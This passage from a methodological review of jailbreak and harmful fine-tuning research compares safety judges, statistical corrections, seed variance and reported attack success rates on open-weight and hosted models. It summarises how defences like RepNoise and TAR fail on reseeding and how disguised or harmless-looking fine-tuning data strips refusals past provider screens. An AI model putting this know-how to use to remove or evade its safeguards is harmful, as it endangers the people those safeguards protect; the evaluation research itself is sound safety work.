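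Souly and colleagues found that part of the overstatement comes from the jailbreaks themselves, which can make a model less capable. They ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a version of the open-weight model Mixtral trained not to refuse. Because Dolphin complies without a jailbreak, a jailbreak can change only the quality of its answers. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers.

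Fine-tuning may not reduce answer quality in this way, since it can remove refusals without distorting the request. Dolphin often gave high-quality answers to harmful requests, which is some evidence of this. The non-refusal rate may therefore overstate how useful the answers are less for a fine-tuned model than for a prompt jailbreak. Researchers still have to measure the difference, since training on narrow or poor data can damage a model in other ways.

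### Six judges on the same answers

Researchers usually check a judge on their own data, which makes it hard to compare judges across papers. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on the same two sets of human-labelled answers. One set, JailbreakQR, has 400 answers from four models, including refusals. The other, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini and leaves out refusals, so the failed jailbreaks in it are harder to recognise. Mu ran five of the judges on the same language model, but the sixth, the HarmBench classifier, is itself a model.

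JADES, a judge that splits each request into weighted sub-questions and scores them separately, performed best on both sets. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of JailbreakQR, where it wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failures as successes. StrongREJECT followed with 89.5% agreement and HarmBench with 88.3%. The judges from two other benchmarks, JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar, did noticeably worse.

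On JailMeter-Eva, the JailbreakBench judge labeled 85.5% of all answers correctly (its accuracy), but only 64.7% of the successes it reported were real (its precision). The set contains 73 successes and 257 failures, so Mu's percentages are enough to calculate how many errors each judge made.

| Judge | Successes found, of 73 | Failures wrongly flagged, of 257 | Accuracy | Precision | False-positive rate | Success rate it would report |
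|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 67 | 10 | 95.2% | 87% | 3.9% | 23.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 65 | 15 | 93.0% | 81% | 5.8% | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 55 | 30 | 85.5% | 64.7% | 11.7% | 25.8% |

The JailbreakBench judge labelled 282 of the 330 answers correctly, but 227 of those were failed jailbreaks. A judge that called every answer a failure would be 78% accurate on this set. Precision is calculated only from the 85 answers that the judge flagged as successes, and it was wrong about 30 of them.

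Even so, the success rate based on the judge's labels would be only 3.7 percentage points above the true 22.1%, because the 18 real successes it missed partly offset its 30 false positives. Low precision is a bigger problem for someone quoting individual answers as proof of a jailbreak than for someone who wants the overall rate.

Precision also changes with the true success rate, even if the judge stays the same. This judge detects 75% of successes and wrongly flags 11.7% of failures. Its precision would be 87% if half of the answers were successes, but 12% if only one in 50 were. A precision figure from one study therefore can't be used in another with a different success rate, though sensitivity and the false-positive rate might carry over.

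Mu attributes the strong results of JADES and StrongREJECT to the way both break the verdict into parts. That may be right, but JailbreakRadar also checks three separate criteria and did worse. A response meets one of these criteria if it provides any of the requested information, or even shows a willingness to provide it. Some of JailbreakRadar's "errors" could therefore come from a different definition of success.

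The ranking has other limits. JADES and JailbreakQR come from the same team, so the labels may reflect the same idea of success as the judge, although JADES also ranked first on the other dataset. Mu tested only English answers. A judge's accuracy also depends on the language model that runs it. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) ran StrongREJECT on Qwen and Ministral models and compared the results with StrongREJECT's own human labels. The average error was 0.38 to 0.39, while Souly and colleagues had reported 0.08 with GPT-4o-mini. A paper that reports using StrongREJECT therefore describes its judge incompletely unless it also names the model that ran it.

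### Answers that one judge had already flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches the much more pessimistic conclusion that judges do only slightly better than chance, on average, in tests of attacks.

The researchers put 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models, using plain prompting and four attacks. They scored every answer with the small, fine-tuned version of the StrongREJECT judge. People then labelled only the answers that this judge had scored above 0.5, rating them from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful and used these labels to test four other judges.

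The main comparison used 2,746 answers, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B. Changing the score at which an answer counts as harmful did not solve the problem. On Llama's answers, one judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

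Combining judges did not help much either, since they sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with research misconduct, found a milder form of the same problem in newer judges. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 96.3% of answers, but each agreed with the human majority on only about 91% of an audited sample.

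*A Coin Flip for Safety* also corrects the attacks' success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. In its leading example, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest after correction. This best-of-N attack sent up to 10,000 small random variations of each request. If a judge wrongly counts one failed answer in 1,000 as a success, and its errors are independent, it will almost certainly do so at least once in 10,000 failures.

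More attempts don't always make false positives a bigger problem. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) had two people check 400 answers that StrongREJECT had marked as successes, and found that repeated sampling was often less affected by false positives than a single attempt. In most of its runs, several answers to a request were harmful, so the request still counted as a success if the judge was wrong about one. Both findings can hold, because a request with one flagged answer in 10,000 is doubtful, while a request with 20 flagged answers in 50 probably contains a real success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per request before counting it as a success.

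#### What the labels can measure

The coin-flip result applies to a narrower question than the paper's title suggests. One judge had already flagged every labelled answer as suspicious. This removed most of the obvious refusals, so the four other judges could not raise their scores by recognising them. The same HarmBench classifier that scored between 45% and 58% here agreed with people on 88.3% of Mu's JailbreakQR answers, which include refusals. Both figures can be right, because judges may be good at separating refusals from harmful answers but poor at sorting answers that another judge has already flagged.

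Labelling only flagged answers also means that nobody looked for successes the StrongREJECT judge had missed. The labels can show the judge's precision, but not its sensitivity or false-positive rate. Multiplying a one-shot success rate by precision removes the false successes without adding back the missed ones, so the result is a lower bound. The check in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* has the same limit, which the paper acknowledges.

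The labels measure compliance, so a labeller could rate malicious code as harmful even if it would not run. With stricter labels based on usefulness, fewer of the flagged answers would have been true successes, so the judge's precision would have been even lower.

Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. The abstract gives 6,642 labels and the list of contributions gives 6,442. The first is probably right, because it equals the 2,370 answers the researchers labelled themselves plus the 4,272 they paid others to label. More importantly, the paper reports 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The StrongREJECT judge's precision on this sample was 22% if the counts are right and 78% if the percentages are right. The paper also says that the number of answers fell as the harm rating rose, which supports the 22% figure. Elsewhere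 it calls the two groups relatively balanced, which fits neither figure well.

A judge with a precision of 22% could still be useful. If 1% of answers were real successes, and the judge found 90% of them while wrongly flagging 3% of the failures, its precision would be 23%. Precision depends on the share of real successes in the sample, so a researcher shouldn't use either figure to correct another study.

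### Correcting a reported rate

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are enough to predict what a judge will report. Let θ be the true success rate, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate. A share θ of the answers are successes, and the judge flags a share *s* of them. The remaining 1 − θ are failures, and it flags a share *f* of those. The expected reported rate *r* is therefore

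$$r = s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

$$\theta=\frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978, under the name Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that act as judges. With a sensitivity of 95%, it gives these results:

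| Reported rate | Corrected, if 10% of failures are flagged | Corrected, if 30% of failures are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 26% | 3% |
| 60% | 59% | 46% |
| 90% | 94% | 92% |

A reported 60% is almost right in the first case and 14 points too high in the second. A reported 90% is slightly too low in both, because most of the answers are successes and the judge misses a few of them. The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is *f*/(*f* + 1 − *s*), which is 67% for the better judge and 86% for the worse one. The reported rate is too high below this point and too low above it. False positives are therefore a bigger problem for claims that an attack works moderately well than for claims that it nearly always works.

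#### When the correction becomes unstable

The correction divides by Youden's *J* (*s* − *f*), the difference between how often the judge flags successes and how often it flags failures. An error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes 1.2 points in the corrected rate when *J* is 0.85, and 10 points when *J* is 0.1.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends that researchers publish *J* with a confidence interval and treat any corrected rate with caution when *J* is low. On a set with equal numbers of successes and failures, *J* is twice the accuracy minus 1. An accuracy of 54%, typical of the results in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, gives a *J* of only 0.08 on that paper's pre-selected answers. An accuracy of 45% makes *J* negative, which means the judge marks failures as successful more often than it marks real successes, and no correction can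 make its verdicts reliable.

The formula can also give impossible results. If a judge marks 5% of a model's answers as successful jailbreaks, and the researcher believes the judge's false-positive rate is 10%, the corrected success rate is about −6%. Chance can cause a small negative value, but a clearly negative one suggests that the false-positive rate was measured on answers unlike the ones in the test.

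### Why a fine-tuned model needs its own labels

Lee and colleagues show that one set of human labels can be used to correct the results for every model, which would save a lot of work, when the models differ only in their true success rates. The judge must flag the same share of successes, and the same share of failures, for each model. Fine-tuning can easily break this condition.

A judge's false-positive rate is an average over different kinds of failure, so it depends on how common each kind is. Suppose a judge wrongly counts as successes 1% of explicit refusals and 30% of other failures, such as vague, off-topic or incoherent answers. If 95% of the base model's failures are explicit refusals, the judge's false-positive rate on that model is about 2.5%. If fine-tuning leaves only 20% of failures as explicit refusals, the rate rises to about 24%, even though the judge's error rate on each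 kind of failure hasn't changed.

In Qi and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo's reported rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on the harmless Alpaca data. A judge that flags successes more often than failures can't have a false-positive rate above the rate it reports, apart from sampling error, so the false-positive rate on the original model was at most about 5.5%. If the false-positive rate stayed within that limit after training, and the judge found 95% of successes, the true rate after training was between 29% and 33%. But if training had raised the false-positive rate to 30%, the true rate would have been only about 3%.

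Qi and colleagues' results don't show that the false-positive rate rose that far, and counting only top scores makes such a rise less likely. But the calculation does show that the result with ten harmful training examples depends less on the judge. The reported rate there was 88.8%, and the corrected rate stays between 90% and 93% whether the false-positive rate is zero or 30%.

If the judge's error rates are the same before and after fine-tuning, the reported increase in the success rate is *J* times the true increase, so an imperfect judge understates the damage. But if the judge's false positive rate rises after fine-tuning, the comparison can show damage where there is none.

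Other evidence suggests that judges' error rates do vary between models. *MultiBreak* (2026), a set of jailbreaks that take several turns of conversation, found especially low agreement between its GPT judge and people on answers from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. Two newer judges gave success rates that differed by about 30% on two of the models. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that even a change in the style of an answer can move a safety judge's measured performance by up to 0.24. People often fine-tune a model specifically to change its style, for example to make its answers shorter or fit a fixed format.

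Fiedler shows that a shared correction can reverse the ranking of two models when the judge's error rates differ between them. He had a judge mark two models' answers to biology questions whose correct answers he knew. The judge had a *J* of 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. The first model was actually better by 4.8 points, but the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. The 95% interval ran from 19 to 49 points behind, so all of it was on the wrong side of zero. These were exam questions, but the arithmetic is the same for jailbreaks.

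Souly and colleagues pool answers from Dolphin, a model trained to stop refusing, with answers from three ordinary models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports such labels more usefully, giving false-positive and false-negative rates separately for each target model and each type of harm, with confidence intervals, based on 600 human-labelled answers. A fine-tuning study could do the same for the base model and each fine-tuned model.

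### How many answers people should label

The number of labels depends on the judge. Suppose it reports 60% with a sensitivity of 95%, and the researcher wants its error rates to add no more than about 5 points either way to the 95% interval. With a false-positive rate of 10%, that takes about 135 labels, split equally between true successes and true failures. With 30%, it takes about 520. These figures come from the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, which adds the uncertainty in the judge's error rates to the uncertainty from the test itself:

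$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of answers that only the judge has labelled, *m*₀ the number of human-labelled failures and *m*₁ the number of human-labelled successes. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each type first, then using the results to decide how to split the rest. In the example with a 30% false-positive rate, labelling about 2.5 failures for every success reduces the total from 520 to about 440.

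They also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. There, however, the reported rate and the false-positive rate are both 30%, so the corrected rate is zero and the interval can extend only upward. Estimating a success rate near 50% with the same precision takes more labels.

#### Human labels without a correction

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, so it can often make better use of the same human labels. The method takes a random sample of a model's answers and subtracts the human success rate on that sample from the judge's. It then subtracts this difference from the judge's rate on the remaining answers. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight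 when its verdicts follow the human labels poorly.

Consider 500 answers from one fine-tuned model, of which people label a random 200. The judge reports 60%, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 30%, so the true rate is about 46%. The formulas give these margins:

| Method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±11.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.9 points |
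| The 200 human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.9 points |

Ignoring the judge gives a better estimate here than two of the three methods that use it. Lee and colleagues work out when this happens for their own correction, assuming unlimited free labels from the judge. If the judge's sensitivity equals the share of failures it labels correctly, and both are below about 85%, the correction does not beat human labels alone at any true success rate. If both are 90%, the correction wins only for true rates between about 17% and 83%. A base model that refuses almost everything falls outside this range, so its rate should come from human labels.

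A study with a few hundred answers per model may not need a statistical correction, because people could label every answer behind the main result. Automated judges are more valuable when a study has many training runs or collects many answers per request. Even then, 100 to 200 human labels for each model in a main comparison would be enough to reveal a seriously unreliable judge, but not to show that the judge works equally well on two models. If people labeled 100 successes and 100 failures from each model, and the judge had a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 30% on both, the difference in *J* would still be uncertain by about 14 points either way.

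#### Choosing and labelling the sample

The sample that people label should include answers that the judge marked as failed jailbreaks. If they label only answers that the judge flagged as successes, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the sample can't contain any successes that the judge missed, so the judge's sensitivity appears to be 100%. A researcher can label extra flagged answers to learn more about false positives, but must then weight the results to match the shares of flagged and unflagged answers in the full test. The labellers shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or what the judge decided.

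Fiedler recommends that a paper state whether its rates are corrected, which method it used, whether the models share error rates, and which sources of random variation its intervals cover. More human labels don't reduce the variation between training jobs.

Human labels also contain errors, especially when labellers judge usefulness. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine reviewers independently labelled the same 40 answers. Their reliability score was 0.88 for the final verdict of safe or unsafe, but only 0.54 and 0.63 for the two judgements behind it, called legitimization and enablement. A single reviewer then labelled the rest of the 859 answers. Using five labellers per answer, as Souly and colleagues did, is safer. A team without five labellers could have two people label a shared subset and publish how often they disagree. The labelling instructions should also specify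 whether an answer must be useful or merely compliant, because a judge checked against one kind of label may have quite different error rates on the other.

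## Experiments on open-weight models: how much results vary between training runs

More human labels give a better estimate of how often one fine-tuned model complies, but they can't show whether a second training run on the same data would have produced a similar model. Researchers have studied this variation between runs mostly on open-weight models, where they can repeat a run as often as their budget allows.

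### What open weights let a researcher control

Anyone who trains an open-weight model chooses every training setting, including the random seed, a number that fixes the order of the examples and the other random choices in training. They also choose the exact version of the model and can keep using it indefinitely. Nobody screens their data or filters the model's answers. OpenAI also lets customers set a seed, but it doesn't disclose its training method, so a customer can't be sure that everything else stayed the same between runs.

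With open-weight models, researchers can trace a difference between two measurements to its cause. Testing the same trained model several times shows how much its answers vary between tests. Retraining it with a new seed adds the variation from training. Researchers can also measure how training changes refusals without a filter hiding the result, whereas a test of a hosted model measures the model and the provider's safeguards together.

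Removing randomness from an experiment can also hide how much results vary between training runs. The experiment on RepNoise, a method meant to make a model's safeguards survive harmful fine-tuning, kept the training examples in a fixed order and always used the model's most likely answer. This left no randomness, so repeating the experiment gave the same figure each time.

### The same attack with another seed

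In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues retested RepNoise using its developers' own protected version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, code, settings and test. (Qi also led the 2023 fine-tuning experiment.) They changed only the order of the training examples, making it random again and using five seeds for each attack. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five resulting models scored almost the same as an unprotected model. The published results lay within the range of the five runs, so the developers had reported a real outcome, but a few more tries would have broken their defence.

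The same paper found even larger variation with TAR, a defence that its developers had applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to suppress hazardous knowledge of biology. The measure is accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. TAR's developers had reported accuracy of about 25% after two attacks and about 45% after a third. When Qi, Wei and colleagues ran each attack five times, the highest accuracy exceeded 60% for all three. The published figures again fell within the range of the reruns, so for two of the attacks, changing only the seed moved accuracy by about 35 points or more.

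Results seem to vary less between training runs when ordinary models are fine-tuned on harmless data. Fraser and colleagues tested their Llama and Mistral models after each of five passes over the data. The share of test requests the model complied with varied most for Llama after four passes over Dolly, when it was 73% for one of the five seeds and 82% for another.

The range of five normally distributed results is on average 2.3 times their standard deviation, so a range of 9 points suggests a standard deviation of about 4. Randomness in the answers to 440 requests could produce a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so most of the variation came from training. The same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 15 points for the two TAR attacks. Qi, Wei and colleagues found that TAR makes the first steps of fine-tuning unstable, which may be why its results vary so much.

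### How many runs a 10-point gap needs

Suppose a paper reports that one attack's success rate is 10 percentage points higher than another's. The table shows how meaningful that gap is at three levels of variation between runs, assuming the paper used the same requests and judge for both attacks.

| Standard deviation between runs | Where the figure comes from | Chance that two equally good attacks differ by 10 points or more after one run each | 95% margin on the difference after five runs each | Runs of each attack for an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point gap |
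|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | The widest spread in Fraser and colleagues | 8% | ±6 points | 4 |
| 10 points | The value assumed for the invented study | 48% | ±15 points | 16 |
| 15 points | The reruns of TAR | 64% | ±22 points | 36 |

Five runs of each attack are a sensible start. With that many, a 10-point gap between the attacks' average results can be distinguished from chance if the standard deviation across runs is below about 7 points. It was below that in the harmless fine-tuning runs but not in the TAR reruns. If the first five runs vary more than that, the researcher should do more runs or drop the claim that one attack is better.

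If five runs give a standard deviation of 4 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11. The figure from Fraser and colleagues is the most extreme from the many combinations they tested, so it probably overstates the usual spread for their models, but they tested no deliberately harmful training data. The TAR calculation is even rougher, because some runs may fail completely while others succeed, and such results don't follow a bell curve. Readers can see this only if a report gives the result of every run, rather than just the average and standard deviation.

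Repeated training is expensive, and Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to keep in mind that a team may have to choose between one run on each of five models and five runs on one. Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two attacks. When a paper claims that a defence holds, the worst run matters more than the average, since an attacker can try as many seeds as they like. Qi, Wei and colleagues recommend reporting that worst result, and the number of runs should be reported with it.

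### Settings, test requests and judges

Training settings also affect the results, however many seeds are run. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine ways of weakening safeguards on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. For all but one of these methods, they ran 40 trials per model with different settings. They then published the most harmful result among the trials in which the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. Every model reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 (on a scale from 0 to 1) under at least one attack.

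These scores describe an attacker who can make 40 tries, so they aren't comparable with another paper's single run. They also include some luck, because the winning trial was selected and scored on the same test. The settings changed from trial to trial, so the spread among the 40 doesn't show how much results would vary if one trial were repeated exactly.

An average over settings can err in the other direction. TAR's developers reported a mean over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of one approach on one dataset. Qi, Wei and colleagues point out that only two of the 28 used the training method that defeated the defence. Those two therefore hardly affected the mean.

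The choice of test requests can even reverse a conclusion. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained two Llama and two Qwen models on five harmless datasets, using four combinations of settings and saving a copy after each of five passes. They tested the resulting 400 copies on 1,840 unsafe requests from four collections. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers much less often than before on one collection and more often on another. Researchers who used only one of these two collections could have reported that the training made the model safer or less safe, depending on which they chose.

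Different scoring methods may explain part of a disagreement about longer training. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness stayed high or kept rising after the first pass over the data, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it usually fell again in later passes. The earlier paper counted compliance, and the later one mainly used Llama Guard, a classifier that detects harmful content. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both measures to the 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Alpaca, Llama Guard's rate fell between the first and fifth passes while the compliance rate rose overall.

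Scores from two versions of one judge can also differ by almost as much as the 10-point gap in the table. In *TamperBench*, the average score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct after malicious attacks was 0.85 when GPT-4o-mini applied the StrongREJECT rubric, and 0.76 with a small model trained to imitate it. Measured accuracy for an early version of TAR rose from about 25% to more than 45%, with no further training, when Qi, Wei and colleagues put the test questions in the model's usual chat format and read the whole answer instead of looking only for a letter. The developers' next version no longer had this weakness.

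Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, had a smaller and less consistent effect. Fraser and colleagues measured higher average harmfulness at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0 for the Llama models but saw no clear difference for Mistral. The ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a team that trained Llama only once could have concluded the opposite.

Individual answers are less stable than the overall rate. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, with no retraining, models switched between refusing and complying on 7.8% of requests at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature 1. Judging each request by a single answer misclassified 7.6% of them, but many of these errors cancel out in the overall rate. If a model refused or complied with equal probability on 19.4% of 440 requests, the overall rate would have a standard deviation of only about 1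 percentage point. Repeated answers are therefore most useful for claims about particular requests.

### Harmful answers from a damaged model

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and much of its ability at the same time. Hossain and colleagues measured this with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question. Qwen3-8B scored 59% before fine-tuning. When they selected the training run solely for the highest harmfulness score, the resulting model scored 18%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

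The harmfulness score alone would make this model look like the most dangerous one in the search. It complies readily but has lost most of the knowledge that could make its answers useful to an attacker. StrongREJECT can miss this loss because it doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, so *TamperBench* excludes trials in which the model loses more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score.

The exclusion doesn't suit every kind of harm, because writing a threat takes far less ability than planning a technical attack. Hossain and colleagues accept that a jailbreak may not always need to preserve the model's abilities. Publishing both scores, measured on the same copy of the model, lets readers apply their own limit.

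Low ability can also make a model look safe. Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 0.76 after malicious attacks and Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.84, although they refused about equally often (12% and 10% of requests). The smaller model scored lower mostly because its answers were worse. Defences can also reduce a model's ability. Qi, Wei and colleagues found that the newer version of TAR cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on school mathematics from 74.4% to 4.8%, and that the model often answered harmless questions about biology with nonsense.

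Accuracy on the customer's own task is a poor substitute for a general test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions, which raised its accuracy on them from 78% to 87%. The share of its responses that Llama Guard judged harmful rose from 27% to 49%. These figures are weak evidence that the model became more capable and less safe, because training on this dataset had taught Qwen models to reply with a single letter, often even in response to harmful requests. When the researchers looked at one such model's answers, they found that Llama Guard had marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

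They also recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text looks to another language model, because high values can reveal incoherent answers. One broad test may be enough to measure general ability. In *TamperBench*, when the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by as much in 79% to 89% of cases. *TamperTest*, another framework for open-weight models, measures safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning, which could show whether refusals disappear before the model's abilities do.

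### What carries over to a hosted service

An open-weight experiment can show that a kind of training weakens refusals, and how much the result varies. It can't show whether a provider would accept the data, so it can't give a success rate per submitted job. Three of the attacks in *TamperBench* come from work on getting past a provider's data screen, but Hossain and colleagues removed the concealment because nobody screens data for open weights. Their scores for these attacks therefore don't measure whether the training data would pass a provider's screen.

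Even harmless data that a provider accepts can affect its model differently from open-weight models. Fraser and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o-mini on the same two datasets that had made Llama and Mistral more harmful, and its harmfulness rate fell below the original model's. OpenAI's log showed a safety evaluation before the company enabled the model, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the improvement came from the training method, a later intervention or the model itself. Despite the lower rate, some of the few replies the fine-tuned model gave to hate-speech requests contained threats or insults of a kind the original model hadn't produced.

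Results also varied widely among five hosted GPT-4o-mini models trained on the same data with different seeds, so a single hosted job is no more trustworthy than a single open-weight run. Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. Hossain and colleagues reached scores of 0.86 on Qwen3-32B and 0.93 on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at least as high as on the versions with 8 billion parameters. These scores can't be used to estimate the result for a hosted model with different safety training.

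Repeating jobs on a hosted service can be affordable. In June 2025, one job on the Alpaca data cost Fraser and colleagues $17.42, so 16 runs on each of two similar datasets would have cost about $560. Access was harder to secure, because OpenAI warned them partway through the tests that their account had broken its rules on political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten of the test requests. They removed those ten, so some of their hosted results are based on 430 requests rather than the 440 used for the open-weight models.

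## Success rates reported for hosted platforms, and whether they can be compared

Researchers have reported headline success rates from 55% to more than 99% for fine-tuning attacks on OpenAI's models. These rates are hard to compare because the researchers used different requests, judges and counting rules, and most didn't say when they ran their tests.

### Six tests since 2023

The two oldest tests were run when OpenAI let only selected users fine-tune GPT-4. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) and *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) both report that the fine-tuned model complied with almost every harmful request. Both teams worked with OpenAI as outside testers.

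Later teams used ordinary commercial services. In *No, of course I can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained two models on data that contained nothing overtly harmful. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) attacked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks Under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings*, Li, Wang and Li (2025) sent OpenAI disguised harmful data. The most recent test, *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026), again used only harmless data.

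Most of the teams took their requests from two public lists. AdvBench has 520 harmful instructions. HEx-PHI, the public version of Qi and colleagues' test set, has 300 requests in ten categories. In the table, the baseline is the rate before fine-tuning, and "apparently" marks an entry inferred from a paper's description.

| Study | Platform | Model version | Test date | Requests | Judge | Attempts per request | Training runs | Baseline | Result | Stated uncertainty |
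|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | OpenAI | GPT-4, apparently June 2023 | Not stated | 59, from AdvBench and their own | One researcher | Apparently 1 | Not stated | 6.8% | 94.9% | Not stated |
| Halawi and colleagues | OpenAI | GPT-4, June 2023 | Not stated | AdvBench, 520 | GPT-4 | Apparently 1 | Not stated | 0.6% | 99.4% | Not stated |
| Kazdan and colleagues | OpenAI | GPT-4o, version not stated | Not stated | HEx-PHI, 300 | GPT-4o, yes or no | Apparently 1 | Not stated | 8.6% | 57% | ±2.9 points |
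| Kazdan and colleagues | AWS | Claude 3 Haiku | Not stated | HEx-PHI, 300 | GPT-4o, yes or no | Apparently 1 | Not stated | 1.3% | 72% | ±1.2 points |
| Murphy and colleagues | OpenAI, Google, AWS | Nine models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku | Not stated | StrongREJECT, 60 | GPT-4o-mini, score from 0 to 1 | Not stated | Not stated | Measured for the original models | Scores of 0.8 or more for the strongest attacks | 95% intervals |
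| Li and colleagues | OpenAI | GPT-4o, version not stated | Not stated | HEx-PHI, size not stated | GPT-4o-mini, top score only | 5, any success counts | 5 | Not stated | 96.2% | ±0.5 points |
| Li and colleagues | OpenAI | GPT-4.1, version not stated | Not stated | HEx-PHI, size not stated | GPT-4o-mini, top score only | 5, any success counts | 5 | Not stated | 95.7% | ±0.6 points |
| Yoon and colleagues | OpenAI | GPT-4o, version not stated | April 2026 | HEx-PHI, 300 | GPT-5-mini, yes or no | 5, averaged | Not stated | 11.9% | 59.1% | ±1.24 points |
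| Yoon and colleagues | OpenAI | GPT-4.1, version not stated | April 2026 | HEx-PHI, 300 | GPT-5-mini, yes or no | 5, averaged | Not stated | 6.6% | 70.2% | ±1.35 points |

The baselines for Yoon and colleagues come from dividing each result by the increase they report, such as 4.96 times for GPT-4o.

Missing dates and version numbers are a bigger problem here than in open-weight research, because a provider can change its data screen, training method or filters while keeping the model's name. A publication date gives only the latest possible date for the tests, which for Murphy and colleagues is July 2025.

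The number of requests also varies widely. Zhan and colleagues' 94.9% is 56 successes in 59 requests, with a Wilson interval of 86% to 98%. They drew the 59 at random from the same two sources as their training requests, so the test measures how the model handles familiar kinds of request. They also wrote 16 requests that were more complex. The model complied with ten of these (63%) at first and with the other six after further conversation, so the rate rises to 100% if the attacker is allowed to continue the conversation.

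### Different baselines for the same model

Readers can quickly check whether two studies are comparable by comparing their baselines, which the attack can't affect. If two teams get very different rates for the same original model, they must have measured under different conditions.

GPT-4 had a baseline of 6.8% in one study and 0.6% in the other. The higher figure represents only 4 of 59 requests, three of which Zhan and colleagues considered ambiguous under OpenAI's policy. On HEx-PHI, GPT-4o's baselines were 8.6% and 11.9%. Chance could explain that gap, although the two teams also used different judge models.

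GPT-3.5 is a more worrying case because its reported results before fine-tuning are hard to reconcile. Zhan and colleagues report that the original model complied with 6.8% of their requests. But *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reports a mean harmfulness score of 4.33 for GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning on harmful data, using AdvBench and the 1-to-5 scale of Qi and colleagues. A mean that high requires at least a third of the answers to have scored 5. The difference must come from the requests, the judge, the model version or the instructions given to the model.

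Mean scores also can't be converted into success rates. The same paper reports that fine-tuning on harmless data raised GPT-4's mean from 1.07 to 4.6. With that mean, the share of answers scoring 5 could be anywhere from 60%, if the rest scored 4, to 90%, if the rest scored 1. Halawi and colleagues give this attack a success rate of 80.8%, compared with 99.4% for their own. The 80.8% figure is within that range, but the mean alone doesn't establish it.

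Halawi and colleagues also say that their result exceeds the 86.9% they cite from Qi and colleagues. But they warn in a footnote that the two figures are not directly comparable, because Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two teams also used different requests.

### Does 97% clearly exceed 57%?

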